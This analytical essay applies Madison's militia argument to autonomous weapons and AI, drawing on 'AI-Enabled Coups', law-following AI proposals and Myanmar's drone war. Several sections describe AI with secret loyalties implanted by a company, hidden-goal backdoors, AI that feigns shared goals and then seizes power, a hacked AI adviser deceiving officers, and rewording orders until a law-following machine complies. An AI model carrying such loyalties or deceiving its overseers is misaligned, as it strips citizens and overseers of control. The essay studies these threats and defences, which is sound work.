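MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people would still think and legislatures would still meet at the old speed. The two years between votes on army money would then bring twenty years' worth of new weapons. They expect slower progress where research needs slow or expensive experiments, so weapons might advance less than this because they usually need plenty of testing.

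A fast and secret build-up is doubtful. Noah Smith points out that China makes almost all the lithium-ion batteries and rare-earth motors that drones use. An American government that wanted millions of drones would have to either import these parts from foreign suppliers, who would see the orders, or build new factories, which takes years and thousands of workers. The programme could also fall behind schedule. DroneXL (2026) reports that Replicator, an earlier Pentagon drone programme, struggled to meet its fielding targets.

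Software is another obstacle. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, revives the objections of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel on an automated missile shield. Parnas argued that nobody could test such a system under realistic conditions, and that programmers made military software dependable by repairing it in the field. Software used to seize power would likewise have to be "reliable when first used". The article also argues that automation has usually created new work for people, who must build, repair and regulate the machines. Ukrainian engineers test drones in combat every day, which partly answers Parnas's objection. But drones that work against Russian trenches have not been tested in Chicago or Houston, where they would have to tell rebels from their neighbours.

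These obstacles are weakest in a country that already makes such machines by the million for civilians. Its government could buy them openly for deliveries, farming and police work and arm them later, so citizens might see the machines for years without recognizing them as an army. The United States does not make them for civilians on that scale, and its military build-up has so far been slow and public. Hegseth wants to put autonomous weapons under a single Autonomous Warfare Command, with its own powers to buy and deploy them, by October 2027.

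## Soldiers and machines that refuse orders

Madison granted that the federal army would obey every order, so only the militia could stop it. Other Federalists thought American soldiers would refuse to attack their own people. On 24 January 1788, five days before No. 46 appeared, Theodore Sedgwick, a lawyer from western Massachusetts, defended the army clause in his state's ratifying convention. According to *Debates in the Convention of the Commonwealth of Massachusetts*, he asked whether anyone could raise an army "for the purpose of enslaving themselves and their brethren". He said the recruits would have to be American freemen and would know what the army was for. He also asked whether such an army could subdue a nation of armed freemen.

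Sedgwick was making Madison's argument about numbers when he asked whether an army could subdue armed freemen. He also asked who would join such an army. Refusal to join works before any battle and does not depend on the ratio of militiamen to regulars. A government that needs 30,000 soldiers fails if they stay at home, even if the militia has no muskets. A few people refusing can also have a large effect, because an officer who does not pass on an order keeps everyone below him from carrying it out, at least for a while.

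Sedgwick had seen militiamen refuse orders from his own side. In September 1786, during Shays' Rebellion, the authorities sent about 1,000 militiamen to protect a court at Great Barrington, in his home county, and by the usual account some 800 of them joined the rebels. But fear can make people willing to serve a tyrant. The day after Sedgwick spoke, a farmer named Jonathan Smith told the convention how the rebels had threatened and robbed their neighbours. He said that if anyone able to protect them had raised his standard, "we should all have flocked to it, even if it had been a ...". Sedgwick also assumed that recruits would know the army's purpose when they enlisted, but a government could raise an army for a foreign war and use it at home afterwards.

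### Seoul in 2024 and Beijing in 1989

Refusal matters most in a coup, because a few battalions can seize power if the rest of the army does nothing. *AI-Enabled Coups* counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. In most coups, a militia of half a million would never face the army. By the time it gathered, the new rulers would be issuing orders from the ministries, and militiamen would have to decide whether to obey.

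Each soldier's choice depends partly on what he expects the others to do. Soldiers who think a coup has already succeeded are likely to join it or stay in their barracks, so plotters try to look as if they have won. *AI-Enabled Coups* similarly argues that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

South Korean soldiers had to decide whether to obey on the night of 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and the military banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. Prosecutors later counted about 1,600 soldiers in the operation, out of armed forces of roughly half a million. Some landed by helicopter at the Assembly and broke in through its windows. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon ordered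 him by telephone to drag the lawmakers out and that he did not carry out the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he told reinforcements not to cross the bridge leading to the Assembly. At about one in the morning, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it a few hours later.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says the commanders who refused orders that night probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Many of the soldiers went where their commanders sent them and then did less than they could have, which falls a little short of refusing. Civilians mattered too, because crowds blocked military vehicles and Assembly staff barricaded the doors. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the resistance of citizens and the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

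In May 1989 the Chinese government declared martial law against students occupying Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and crowds stopped the first columns of troops on their way into the city. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, refused to lead it against the protesters. The government removed him, much as Pulteney had warned in the speech that Brutus reprinted, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. On the night of 3 June the 38th Army advanced under other officers, and its soldiers shot into the crowds along the western approach to the square. Estimates of the number of people killed in the city range from several hundred to several thousand.

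Time explains much of the difference. The Chinese leaders had two weeks to replace Xu and bring in troops from other provinces, while Yoon had about six hours. The South Korean soldiers also had another lawful authority to look to, the Assembly, which voted to end martial law while they were still in the building. Some members of China's legislature tried to call an emergency session but failed. In an American crisis, state governments could likewise offer federal soldiers a rival authority. Giving those soldiers a reason to hesitate might do as much good as organising the militia, which is the role Madison wanted for the states.

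### Machines loyal to one person

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their policies, and workers to keep the economy running. AI systems that could do all this work might be "singularly loyal", meaning trained to put one person's orders above everything else. A leader with such systems would not need anyone's support for a coup, and afterwards he could replace the people who had helped him, including his closest allies.

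Copies of the same software also lack the variety that makes it likely that someone in a group of people will refuse an order. If an order has to pass through ten officers, any of whom could stop it, and each independently has a one in ten chance of refusing, it gets through about 35 per cent of the time. Ten machines running identical software would all obey or all refuse, so with the same one in ten chance of refusal, the order would get through 90 per cent of the time. Real officers influence one another, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but people seldom agree as completely as copies would.

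*AI-Enabled Coups* describes four ways in which someone could use military AI to seize power.

| Route | Who could use it | What has to go wrong first |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | A head of state or senior commander | The military deploys machines that obey this person even when the order is unlawful |
| Secret loyalties | Most likely the head of an AI company | Inspectors miss a hidden loyalty that the company built into the machines |
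| Hacking | A group with much better hacking tools than the defenders | Many machines share the same weaknesses |
| Rapid build-up | A ruler or company with sole use of very advanced AI | Nobody notices the new weapons in time |

A flawed command structure is closest to the danger Madison discussed. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, so a president could reasonably ask for robots that follow his orders. In one of the report's scenarios, a military rushes to replace soldiers with robots because war seems close. It trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but gives them no rule for when the two conflict, so they sometimes carry out his illegal orders. Today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping its use lawful, a safeguard that is lost when the operators are removed.

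AI systems with secret loyalties could help someone no voter had chosen seize power. A company's chief executive could order its AI systems to make the next generation loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including those that control weapons. Researchers have already trained AI models to hide a goal until a signal appears. Doing this to a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very hard today because it takes a lot of technical work, but it would be easier if AI did most of that work. Madison and Hamilton expected voters and state legislatures to watch Congress, but neither would be watching a private laboratory.

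Hackers could take over an army of robots overnight. Madison's regulars would have been in scattered garrisons, and nobody could have secretly won them all over on the same day. If one AI project designed most of a country's military robots, an attacker might be able to use a single flaw to disable some and take control of the rest.

AI could also help plotters carry out a coup while the army still consisted of people. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario in which nearly all officers rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it so that it tells the officers that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Officers in Kwak's position might then carry out their orders because they think nobody else is refusing.

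The check can weaken even if nobody is plotting to seize power. A government might automate its police and army step by step to save money or keep up with rival countries, and use software to predict and break up protests. Each step could be lawful and popular, but if a ruler later gave an unlawful order, there might be few people left who could refuse it.

### A force that obeys no human

People planning a coup might be wrong about whether their machines are loyal. *AI-Enabled Coups* considers AI systems that pretend to share their users' goals while pursuing others. A coup that relied on such systems might succeed at first, but the systems could then take power for themselves. Madison did not consider an army with no human master, but some of his reasoning still applies to one.

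Madison's premise about allegiance might hold better against machines that answered to nobody than against a president. Federal soldiers would have no usurper to serve, so they and the militia could end up on the same side. Many citizens would support a president of their own party against the states, but few would knowingly support such machines. The main danger would be deception, if the machines appeared to act for one political side or paid people to help them. State governments could still organise resistance if they could communicate through channels the machines did not control.

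Madison's political safeguards would not apply to an automated force. He expected the federal government to restrain itself because it depended on the people, but an automated force does not depend on votes or recruits. Workers could still refuse to supply it with electricity and spare parts. This might be the strongest form of refusal left, but it would last only until machines could do that work too.

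The occupation ratio would also be a less reliable guide. A usurping Congress would have wanted taxpayers and a working economy, so it would have had to govern the people it defeated. A force with no use for human labour or taxes might not try to govern anyone. It could hold the places it needed and drive people away from them, which takes far fewer machines than policing every county.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

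If soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, engineers might be able to build machines that do the same. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should serve their users only within the law. They define an AI agent as a system that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert can. They call agents that would break the law for their users "AI henchmen", and warn that a government staffed mostly by henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents and to require developers to build agents that rigorously obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law, above all in government.

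Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors point out that current AI systems can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability. The proposal also has a precedent in the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that an employee who breaks the law for an employer is still responsible, and the proposal extends this idea to machines.

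Governments are a particular concern because the threat of later punishment only weakly restrains them. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, give reasons including legal immunity, possible pardons and the government's practice of paying damages its employees owe. Human officials still have some fear of prison or disgrace, and most have a conscience. An AI system that merely does what its user wants has none of these by default, so its designers would have to build in the restraint.

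Law-following machines could be more dependable than soldiers in some ways. Nobody could threaten them with a prison sentence like Xu's, and engineers could test their responses to thousands of illegal orders in advance, which no army can do with its recruits. But an official who controls the machines can keep rewording an illegal order. If a machine refused 99 times out of 100, and each new wording were an independent attempt, he would have about a 63 per cent chance of success within 100 attempts. Recording every request and letting outsiders review the records would make this riskier for him. He might also have the machines retrained, which is quicker than replacing a general.

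Some steps towards a coup may break no law. *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that inserting a secret loyalty into an AI system might not be illegal, so the rules would have to ban it separately. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some acts are harmless when a person does them but damaging when AI does them at superhuman speed or scale. A police officer may lawfully watch a public street, but a system that watches every street could make it hard to organise any opposition. Many legal rules also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to machines.

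### Who decides what is lawful

Madison's case is harder because he imagined federal and state authorities each claiming to act lawfully. The scholars at the 2025 workshop discussed having a machine predict how a court would rule and act on the prediction. The dispute over the California National Guard shows the difficulty, since the appeals panel that first let the president keep the troops eventually ruled against him. A machine that obeyed whichever court order was in force would have remained under the president's command for more than six months. One that predicted the final ruling might have refused from the start, but it would have defied a lawful command if its prediction had been wrong.

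The appendix to *AI-Enabled Coups* considers three ways to settle doubtful cases.

1. A machine could infer what the people who wrote its rules meant. This would give those people too much power, since they might have had intentions that nobody else could find in the text. For the Constitution it might not help anyway, because in 1788 Madison defended both the states' power to resist and a federal power to call out their militia.
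2. A machine could follow a court or committee. But if every machine deferred completely to a court, the judges could take over the government themselves. Human soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed all the powers of Congress and the president.
3. A machine could judge for itself what a reasonable reading of the law would be. It might then accept a loophole that its designers had never thought of, and in a quarrel between Washington and the states it would become the arbiter.

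The report's firmest recommendation is to test the machines on a very large number of unlikely and controversial cases before anyone relies on them. Those cases should include a governor and a president each claiming command of the same troops.

In many such disputes, a machine that followed current American law would side with the federal government, because federal law overrides state law and *Martin v. Mott* put the president's judgement above the militiaman's. If a usurping Congress passed its measures properly and the courts upheld them, the machine would enforce them. It would also have no reason to act on Hamilton's right of self-defence, which is not enacted law. Law-following machines would therefore protect citizens better from a president who ignores the law, as Yoon did when he sent troops against the Assembly, than from a government that changes the law to suit itself.

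*AI-Enabled Coups* more tentatively suggests a rule that would avoid much of this difficulty. Under the rule, autonomous weapons would never fire on a country's own citizens, and only human soldiers could deal with a rebellion. This would restore Sedgwick's check without machines having to decide whether to follow a governor's orders or a president's. Lincoln and Eisenhower could have followed the rule, since both had to rely on human soldiers. But a government could still use machines to find and track its opponents, then send a few loyal soldiers to arrest them.

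The current rules are much weaker. Forethought points out that American autonomous weapons are governed only by a Pentagon directive, which the department could cancel at any time. It suggests that Congress add limits to the defence bills it has to pass every year, such as requiring geofencing, software that stops a weapon from working outside a set area. The voters and legislators whom Hamilton expected to watch the army would then have something specific to look for in each bill.

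### Several suppliers

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments guard against secret loyalties by buying military AI from several independent companies, so that no single supplier could stage a coup with its own machines. The companies would also have to design their weapons with different AI systems, because the developer of a shared system could corrupt all of the weapons.

Dividing the army among several suppliers would restore a balance of numbers, with machines on both sides. If three suppliers each provided a third of the army and one third turned traitor, the traitors would face twice as many loyal machines. Under Lanchester's square law, the loyal machines would have four times the traitors' strength if they were equally good and fought together. With only two equal suppliers, the fight would be even. But the plotters could succeed if the rest did nothing. The loyal machines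 would therefore have to be ready to fight the traitors without waiting for orders from someone the plotters had captured, and machines with that much freedom would be dangerous in themselves.

There may also be too few AI suppliers. *AI-Enabled Coups* reported that, as of April 2025, only three companies had ever held the top score on one demanding test of scientific knowledge, and predicted that rising costs would reduce the number of leading developers.

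Buying from several companies does little to restrain a president, who would command every company's machines. It could even help him, since a government with other suppliers can more easily drop one that objects to an order. Forethought also notes that companies are badly placed to police their government customers, because the contracts often forbid the companies to keep any data. In a dispute between federal and state authorities, machines from different companies might interpret the law differently, which could leave the army divided or paralysed. A divided army would be hard to use for a quick seizure of power, but it would be a poor defence against a foreign enemy.

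### Officers over small groups

Another reply is to keep people in the posts where refusal matters most. *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests giving each junior officer a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could command a large force only through many human subordinates. Alternatively, large groups of weapons could act only with the approval of several officials, and a court might be able to veto the order.

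The more machines each officer commands, the fewer people a plotter has to persuade. Suppose a coup needs 2,000 machines and each officer has a one in ten chance of refusing. If each officer commands 100 machines, the plotter needs 20 officers, and the chance that all of them go along is about 12 per cent. If each commands 1,000, he needs only two, and the chance rises to 81 per cent. A plotter would choose the most loyal officers, so his true odds would be better in both cases. An army that wants to reduce its staff has a strong reason to let each officer command more machines, which leaves fewer people who could refuse. A legal limit on how much autonomous force one person may command, which Forethought also proposes, would have to withstand that pressure, especially in wartime.

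Human officers wouldn't know any better than machines whether the governor or the president was right. But people can hesitate, ask a lawyer or carry out an order slowly, and in Seoul a few hours of such delay gave the Assembly time to vote. Designers could build a similar delay into machines for orders that involve force at home, although it could do harm if the rebellion were real.

The officers' loyalties would matter as much as their number. Madison relied on militia officers appointed by the states, but the federal government would appoint the officers over its machines, and a president who expected resistance could fill those posts in advance. Even if governors appointed some of the officers, the president could lawfully take command of them, as Eisenhower did with the Arkansas Guard in 1957.

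*AI-Enabled Coups* also proposes a remote off-switch that would work whatever the AI had learned to do. If only the president held the switch, it would not protect the states from him. If a governor could use it alone, one state could disable part of the national defence, much as three governors withheld their militia from Madison in 1812. A switch that needed several governors to act together would be closer to Madison's argument in No. 46, which relied on the states combining.

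## Drones in the hands of citizens and states

An automated force would let a government do without soldiers, but cheap machines could also arm its opponents. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, the English writer George Orwell argued that ages in which the main weapon was costly or hard to make tended towards despotism, and that when it was cheap and simple "the common people have a chance". He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones.

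Orwell argued that the easier a weapon is to make, the more it tends to help ordinary people against the powerful. Only three or four countries seemed able to build an atom bomb, so he expected it to strengthen them against everybody else. People could make muskets almost anywhere, and he thought this had made the American and French revolutions possible. The rule is a loose one, since kings' standing armies used muskets too, and Orwell himself expected exceptions. He also wrote that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak" only "so long as there is no answer to it".

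Drones, like rifles, can be cheap enough for individuals to buy. DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025) reports that rebels there can get a one-way attack drone for as little as a few hundred dollars. Software that steers a drone to a target can run on a cheap chip, and anyone with a copy can make another for almost nothing. But a few companies train the most capable AI systems, in data centres that cost billions of dollars. If directing thousands of machines at once takes AI of that kind, governments and large companies will be able to do it first.

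Orwell's rule also assumes that every weapon needs a person to use it. When muskets were cheap, the side with more people could fire more of them, so Madison could judge strength by counting citizens. The same is true of drones that each need a pilot. When drones need no pilots, the number each side has depends on its budget, and a fall in price leaves the ratio unchanged. Suppose a government has $1 billion for drones and rebels have $10 million. If the price drops from $3,000 to $300, both can buy ten times as many, and the government still has a hundred times as many as the rebels. The rebels do gain from the lower price, because 33,000 drones can threaten an army that 3,300 could not.

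Armed groups in many countries already use drones. Islamic State fighters bombed Iraqi troops with them in Mosul in 2016 and 2017. In late 2024 Syrian rebels with their own drone units overthrew Bashar al-Assad in less than two weeks, although much of his army stopped fighting. The heaviest use by rebels has been in Myanmar. *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific* (2026), by Su Mon Thant of the conflict monitor ACLED, reports 4,704 events involving drones there between January 2021 and October 2025. Pakistan, the next highest country in the region, had 110.

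### Myanmar since 2021

Myanmar's army overthrew an elected government in February 2021 and killed hundreds of protesters over the next few months. *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) gives its strength as about 350,000 personnel, though some researchers think the true number was less than half that. In a country of about 54 million people, even the higher figure is 0.65 per cent of the population, within Madison's ceiling, and about 6.5 soldiers per thousand inhabitants, a third of the ratio Quinlivan associated with successful control.

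Some of the army's opponents were ethnic armies that had fought the central government for decades and already had officers, territory and weapons. Others were new groups called People's Defence Forces, which protesters who fled the cities formed, often in areas with no recent history of rebellion. These new groups had wide public support but very few guns, so they turned to commercial drones, which they could buy online and bring over the border from China or Thailand. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) dates their first reported drone attack to December 2021. Videos of such attacks encouraged imitators and donors. According to DW, skill with drones also helped the new groups win the cooperation of the older ethnic armies.

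In October 2023 an alliance of three ethnic armies in Myanmar launched Operation 1027, an offensive in which the attackers probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs from drones. They took most of northern Shan State, on the Chinese border, and other groups then launched their own offensives. By the end of 2024 the resistance held over 40 per cent of the country, and the army had stable control of only about a fifth. Arnold thinks drones were essential because the rebels had no aircraft and little artillery for attacking fortified towns, but he gives as much weight to the army's exhaustion and the alliance's careful planning.

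Myanmar's army had paid little attention to cheap drones before these defeats. In mid-2024 it bought between 2,000 and 3,000 agricultural drones from China, set up a drone directorate with Chinese and Russian support, and put jammers in almost all its major bases. DW reports ACLED's monthly counts of drone strikes, which treat all the strikes on one place in one day as a single event. In January 2024 the resistance carried out more than 130 and the army five or six. In February 2025 the army carried out nearly 50 and the resistance fewer than 40. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) gives a tally from late February 2026 of 40 strikes by the army and 12 by the People's Defence Forces.

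The army also took up other cheap aircraft. ACLED recorded two incidents involving the army's motorised paragliders in 2024 and 353 in 2025, according to The Guardian (2026). The army still had its jets and helicopters, which the resistance could not afford to match. DVB's *Changing Conflict Dynamics in Myanmar* (2026) finds that fighting on the ground levelled off after 2024, while the army's air and drone strikes kept rising and peaked in 2025.

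All this has won back rather little land for the army. At the end of 2025 resistance forces still held about 38 per cent of the country and 87 towns, and the army had retaken 15, according to ISP-Myanmar's *Regime Loses Control of an Estimated 38 Percent of Territory* (2026). By the end of June 2026 the army had recaptured 22 of the 101 towns it had lost since the coup, three of them through Chinese mediation, but only 8.86 per cent of the lost territory (ISP-Myanmar's *Nine Percent of Lost Territories Recaptured by the MAF* (2026)). That would leave about 37 per cent of the country outside its control, though the institute's maps differ somewhat in method and one from May 2026 gives 39 per cent.

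The resistance has nevertheless grown weaker. In September 2026 its drones reached a heavily guarded air base at Mandalay and closed the airport there for two days, but AP's *Myanmar resistance group says it hit a military air base* found no immediate evidence of damage. In November state media said the army had captured a regional resistance headquarters and ten other bases in the south. A military-backed government took office in April 2026 after elections that excluded much of the country, with the coup's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, as president. In the Straits Times' *Myanmar military strikes central heartland to crush resistance*, International Crisis Group analyst Richard Horsey says the army wants to force armed groups into talks on its own terms and to punish people in areas it does not control.

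Observers mostly expect neither side to win soon. In mid-2025 ACLED thought the army might be gaining a clear advantage in drones but was too thinly spread for this to change the balance on the ground. A year later ACLED (2026) expected the army to exploit a weakened resistance in central Myanmar but not to win decisively in the near term. Arnold sees a risk of prolonged stalemate, with the army in the central regions and the resistance in the countryside and along the borders. He argues that drones cannot replace the soldiers needed to retake and hold so much ground.

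Orwell's condition therefore mattered a great deal in Myanmar. Drones gave the resistance an advantage for about three years, until the army found an answer. But the army, which outnumbered and outgunned the resistance, lost over a third of the country and has not recovered it. The resistance began with homemade weapons and did better than a pessimist would have predicted. The war is a poor guide to how a fully automated force would perform, because people piloted the drones on both sides. The army was also short of men, and conscription, which began in February 2024, supplied possibly 70,000 or more for its offensives. A government whose machines could patrol and guard would not have had that shortage.

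The war also offers some support for Madison's view that organisation matters more than private weapons. The ethnic armies, with established officers and home territory, made the largest gains. The People's Defence Forces were numerous and popular, but the opposition's shadow government could not combine them into larger formations. Su Mon Thant counts more than 3,300 armed groups fighting the army. After the three allied armies took their home areas, they did not advance into the centre of the country, partly because of pressure from China. Madison, by contrast, was counting on state governments to help one another after their own territory was safe.

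### What decides who gains

Low prices let poor groups start fighting with drones, but they may not be able to sustain it. Agricultural drones that cost resistance groups about $3,000 in 2023 cost around $6,250 by 2025. Su Mon Thant told DW that while a resistance group is trying to get two drones in three months, the army can order a thousand from China at once.

The price rose partly because China makes most of the parts. The army asked China in September 2024 to stop supplying its opponents, and China tightened its border controls that autumn. Zachary Abuza, a professor at the National War College in Washington, thinks this slowed the rebels' buying but did not stop it, because there are so many sellers. Arnold concludes that China can use drones to prop up a friendly government at little cost to itself. American citizens would instead depend on the federal government, which controls imports.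 Its communications regulator has largely stopped approving new foreign-made models since December 2025, although people can still fly the ones they own.

Software and computing power favour governments more clearly than drones do. Chinese firms have supplied Myanmar's army with facial-recognition cameras and tools for intercepting messages and tracking phones. A rebel group that copied the software would still lack the cameras, and it could not demand the networks and records these systems depend on, as a government can. Cheap AI would help the weaker side more with translation, planning and steering drones, which require little data about the population.

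Jamming was the answer to drones that Orwell's condition anticipated. One small group in the Sagaing region told ACLED that it had gone back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones. Jammed drones have also crashed into civilian buildings, including one that destroyed a monastery and injured a novice monk in November 2023. But jamming can also make ordinary fighters important again. In the battle for Falam, a town in Chin State, the besieged army garrison kept its jammers on, and the resistance captured the base with small arms. Jamming equipment is also spreading. Burma News International reported in September 2026 that the Arakan Army, one of the strongest ethnic armies, had brought down junta drones by electronic means, including some that carried supplies to a besieged base (*Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*). Drones that steer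 themselves would make jamming less useful, and the side that got them first would benefit.

Mass production is the state advantage that citizens would find hardest to copy. Myanmar's resistance assembles drones in workshops with parts from abroad, while the army has factories and advice from Chinese technicians. Ukraine is also the weaker side in its war, but it makes drones by the million because it has a government that can tax, borrow, place large orders and receive foreign aid openly. A population without such a government could buy or build many drones and still run out in a long war. American citizens have state governments that could place the orders.

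### What the states have

The American states together spend roughly $3 trillion a year, about a third of it from federal grants. Half a million one-way drones would cost $1.5 billion, or 0.05 per cent of that total spending. So the states could afford a large stock of cheap drones, but they have very few.

State defense forces are beginning to fly drones for emergencies. The Georgia State Defense Force (2026) has set up a drone unit to support state and local agencies, which held its first field exercise in October 2025. Florida revived its State Guard in 2022, and DroneDJ's *Florida State Guard expands disaster response with Event 38 drones* reports that the force has received drones for training and disaster response. Vertical Aviation International (2026) reports that the force has also fitted its aircraft with sensors that use AI to process what they detect, in an article that quotes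 the supplier praising the purchase. None of these announcements mentions weapons.

The National Guard has more equipment and experience. Texas units have flown small drones over the Mexican border since 2023, mainly to watch for smugglers. In Florida, an officer who wanted drones for his unit's federal war mission could get only state money, so he had to justify them as useful for hurricanes and damage assessment. The state paid just over $800,000 for 48 drones, or nearly $17,000 each, according to NGAUS, the National Guard's association. The president can take the unit into federal service. If that happened, Florida might have a legal claim to the drones, but the trained operators would have to go with the unit.

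Federal law also limits what a state can do with drones of its own:

- Congress permits state defense forces by statute, for use within their own state, and could withdraw the permission.
- The Federal Aviation Administration controls the airspace, and since 2018 nobody has been allowed to fly an armed drone without its authorisation.
- Federal communications law bans jammers, and this applies to state and local police as well as to private citizens.
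- Damaging a drone in flight can be a federal crime, because the law treats it as an aircraft. In December 2025 Congress let state and local police bring down dangerous drones, but they need federal training and approved equipment.

In the crisis Madison imagined, the states would presumably ignore these laws, as the colonies ignored Parliament's. But the laws determine what the states can buy and practise with beforehand. A state that began buying and practising only after the crisis started would be in the position of Myanmar's resistance in 2021, and would have no friendly border to buy across unless it bordered Canada or Mexico.

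### A counterweight to the federal force

The argument for giving states automated forces rests on Madison's premise about organisation, with machines in place of militiamen. A state has officers, a budget and a legislature that can question the governor, all of which Myanmar's newer groups lacked. Fifty separate forces would be harder to hack on a single day than one national force, as long as they did not all use the same software. Each state would only have to be so hard to control that nobody would try, which would not require defeating the federal force.

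Cost alone might not be enough of a deterrent. Myanmar's army has failed to retake the countryside mainly because it has too few soldiers, a problem an automated federal force might not have. If the Pentagon spent far more on machines in an emergency, the states would probably lose an arms race unless most of them took part and had years to prepare.

Hamilton had argued against separate state forces in No. 25. If each state provided for its own defence, exposed states such as New York would have to arm most heavily. Their neighbours would take alarm and look for "some counterpoise". Forces "nourished by mutual jealousy" would grow beyond any real need, and the states could use them to destroy the Union. The Articles of Confederation forbade states to keep troops without the consent of Congress, but Hamilton noted that Massachusetts had raised some anyway during its rebellion.

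Hamilton and Madison agreed that in a quarrel the people would side with their states. Madison therefore saw the states as a dependable check on a federal army. But Hamilton thought the people were most in danger when those they least suspected held the means of injuring their rights, so an army was safer with the federal government, which they would watch more jealously. The southern states' treatment of Black citizens and Governor Faubus's use of the Guard at Little Rock partly support his warning. A governor with obedient machines could do what Faubus did without needing willing Guardsmen, and a president would find it harder to stop him.

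Rivalry between states could be worse with automated forces than with militias. By the earlier estimate from the 1790 census, Virginia could have raised about eleven times as many militiamen as Delaware. The size of an automated force would depend on spending, and California's economy is roughly ninety times the size of Vermont's. The states are also divided by party. When Texas sent Guardsmen to Illinois in 2025, a federal judge could stop the deployment because everyone involved obeyed the court. If two hostile states had automated forces near a shared border, a crashed drone or a false alarm could start an exchange before either governor could intervene. Requiring human approval for every use of force would reduce that danger, but it would also slow the states' response to a federal attack.

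A state's drones would be easier to seize than the muskets Madison had in mind, which were kept in several hundred thousand homes. When British soldiers marched to Concord in April 1775 to destroy the colonists' military stores, the militia could fight them on the way back because most of its weapons were elsewhere. Drones in a few state warehouses would be an obvious first target. The federal government could also pressure the companies that update the drones' software, and many drones navigate by GPS, which the federal military runs. Thieves or disloyal officials might also take the drones, and fifty state arsenals would give them more opportunities. Spreading the drones among volunteers' homes would protect them from a federal raid but make theft and misuse more likely.

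Some of these objections weaken if the states hold mainly defensive equipment. Sensors and jammers around a state capitol, a court or a broadcasting station would threaten neighbouring states much less than attack drones, and in Myanmar jamming did much to end the resistance's advantage. A governor could still misuse jammers, for example by grounding the drones of journalists filming a protest, and jammers would do little against drones that need no radio link. States would have to train with this equipment before a crisis. Congress would first have to relax the ban on jamming, and would have every reason to refuse if it planned to overrule the states.
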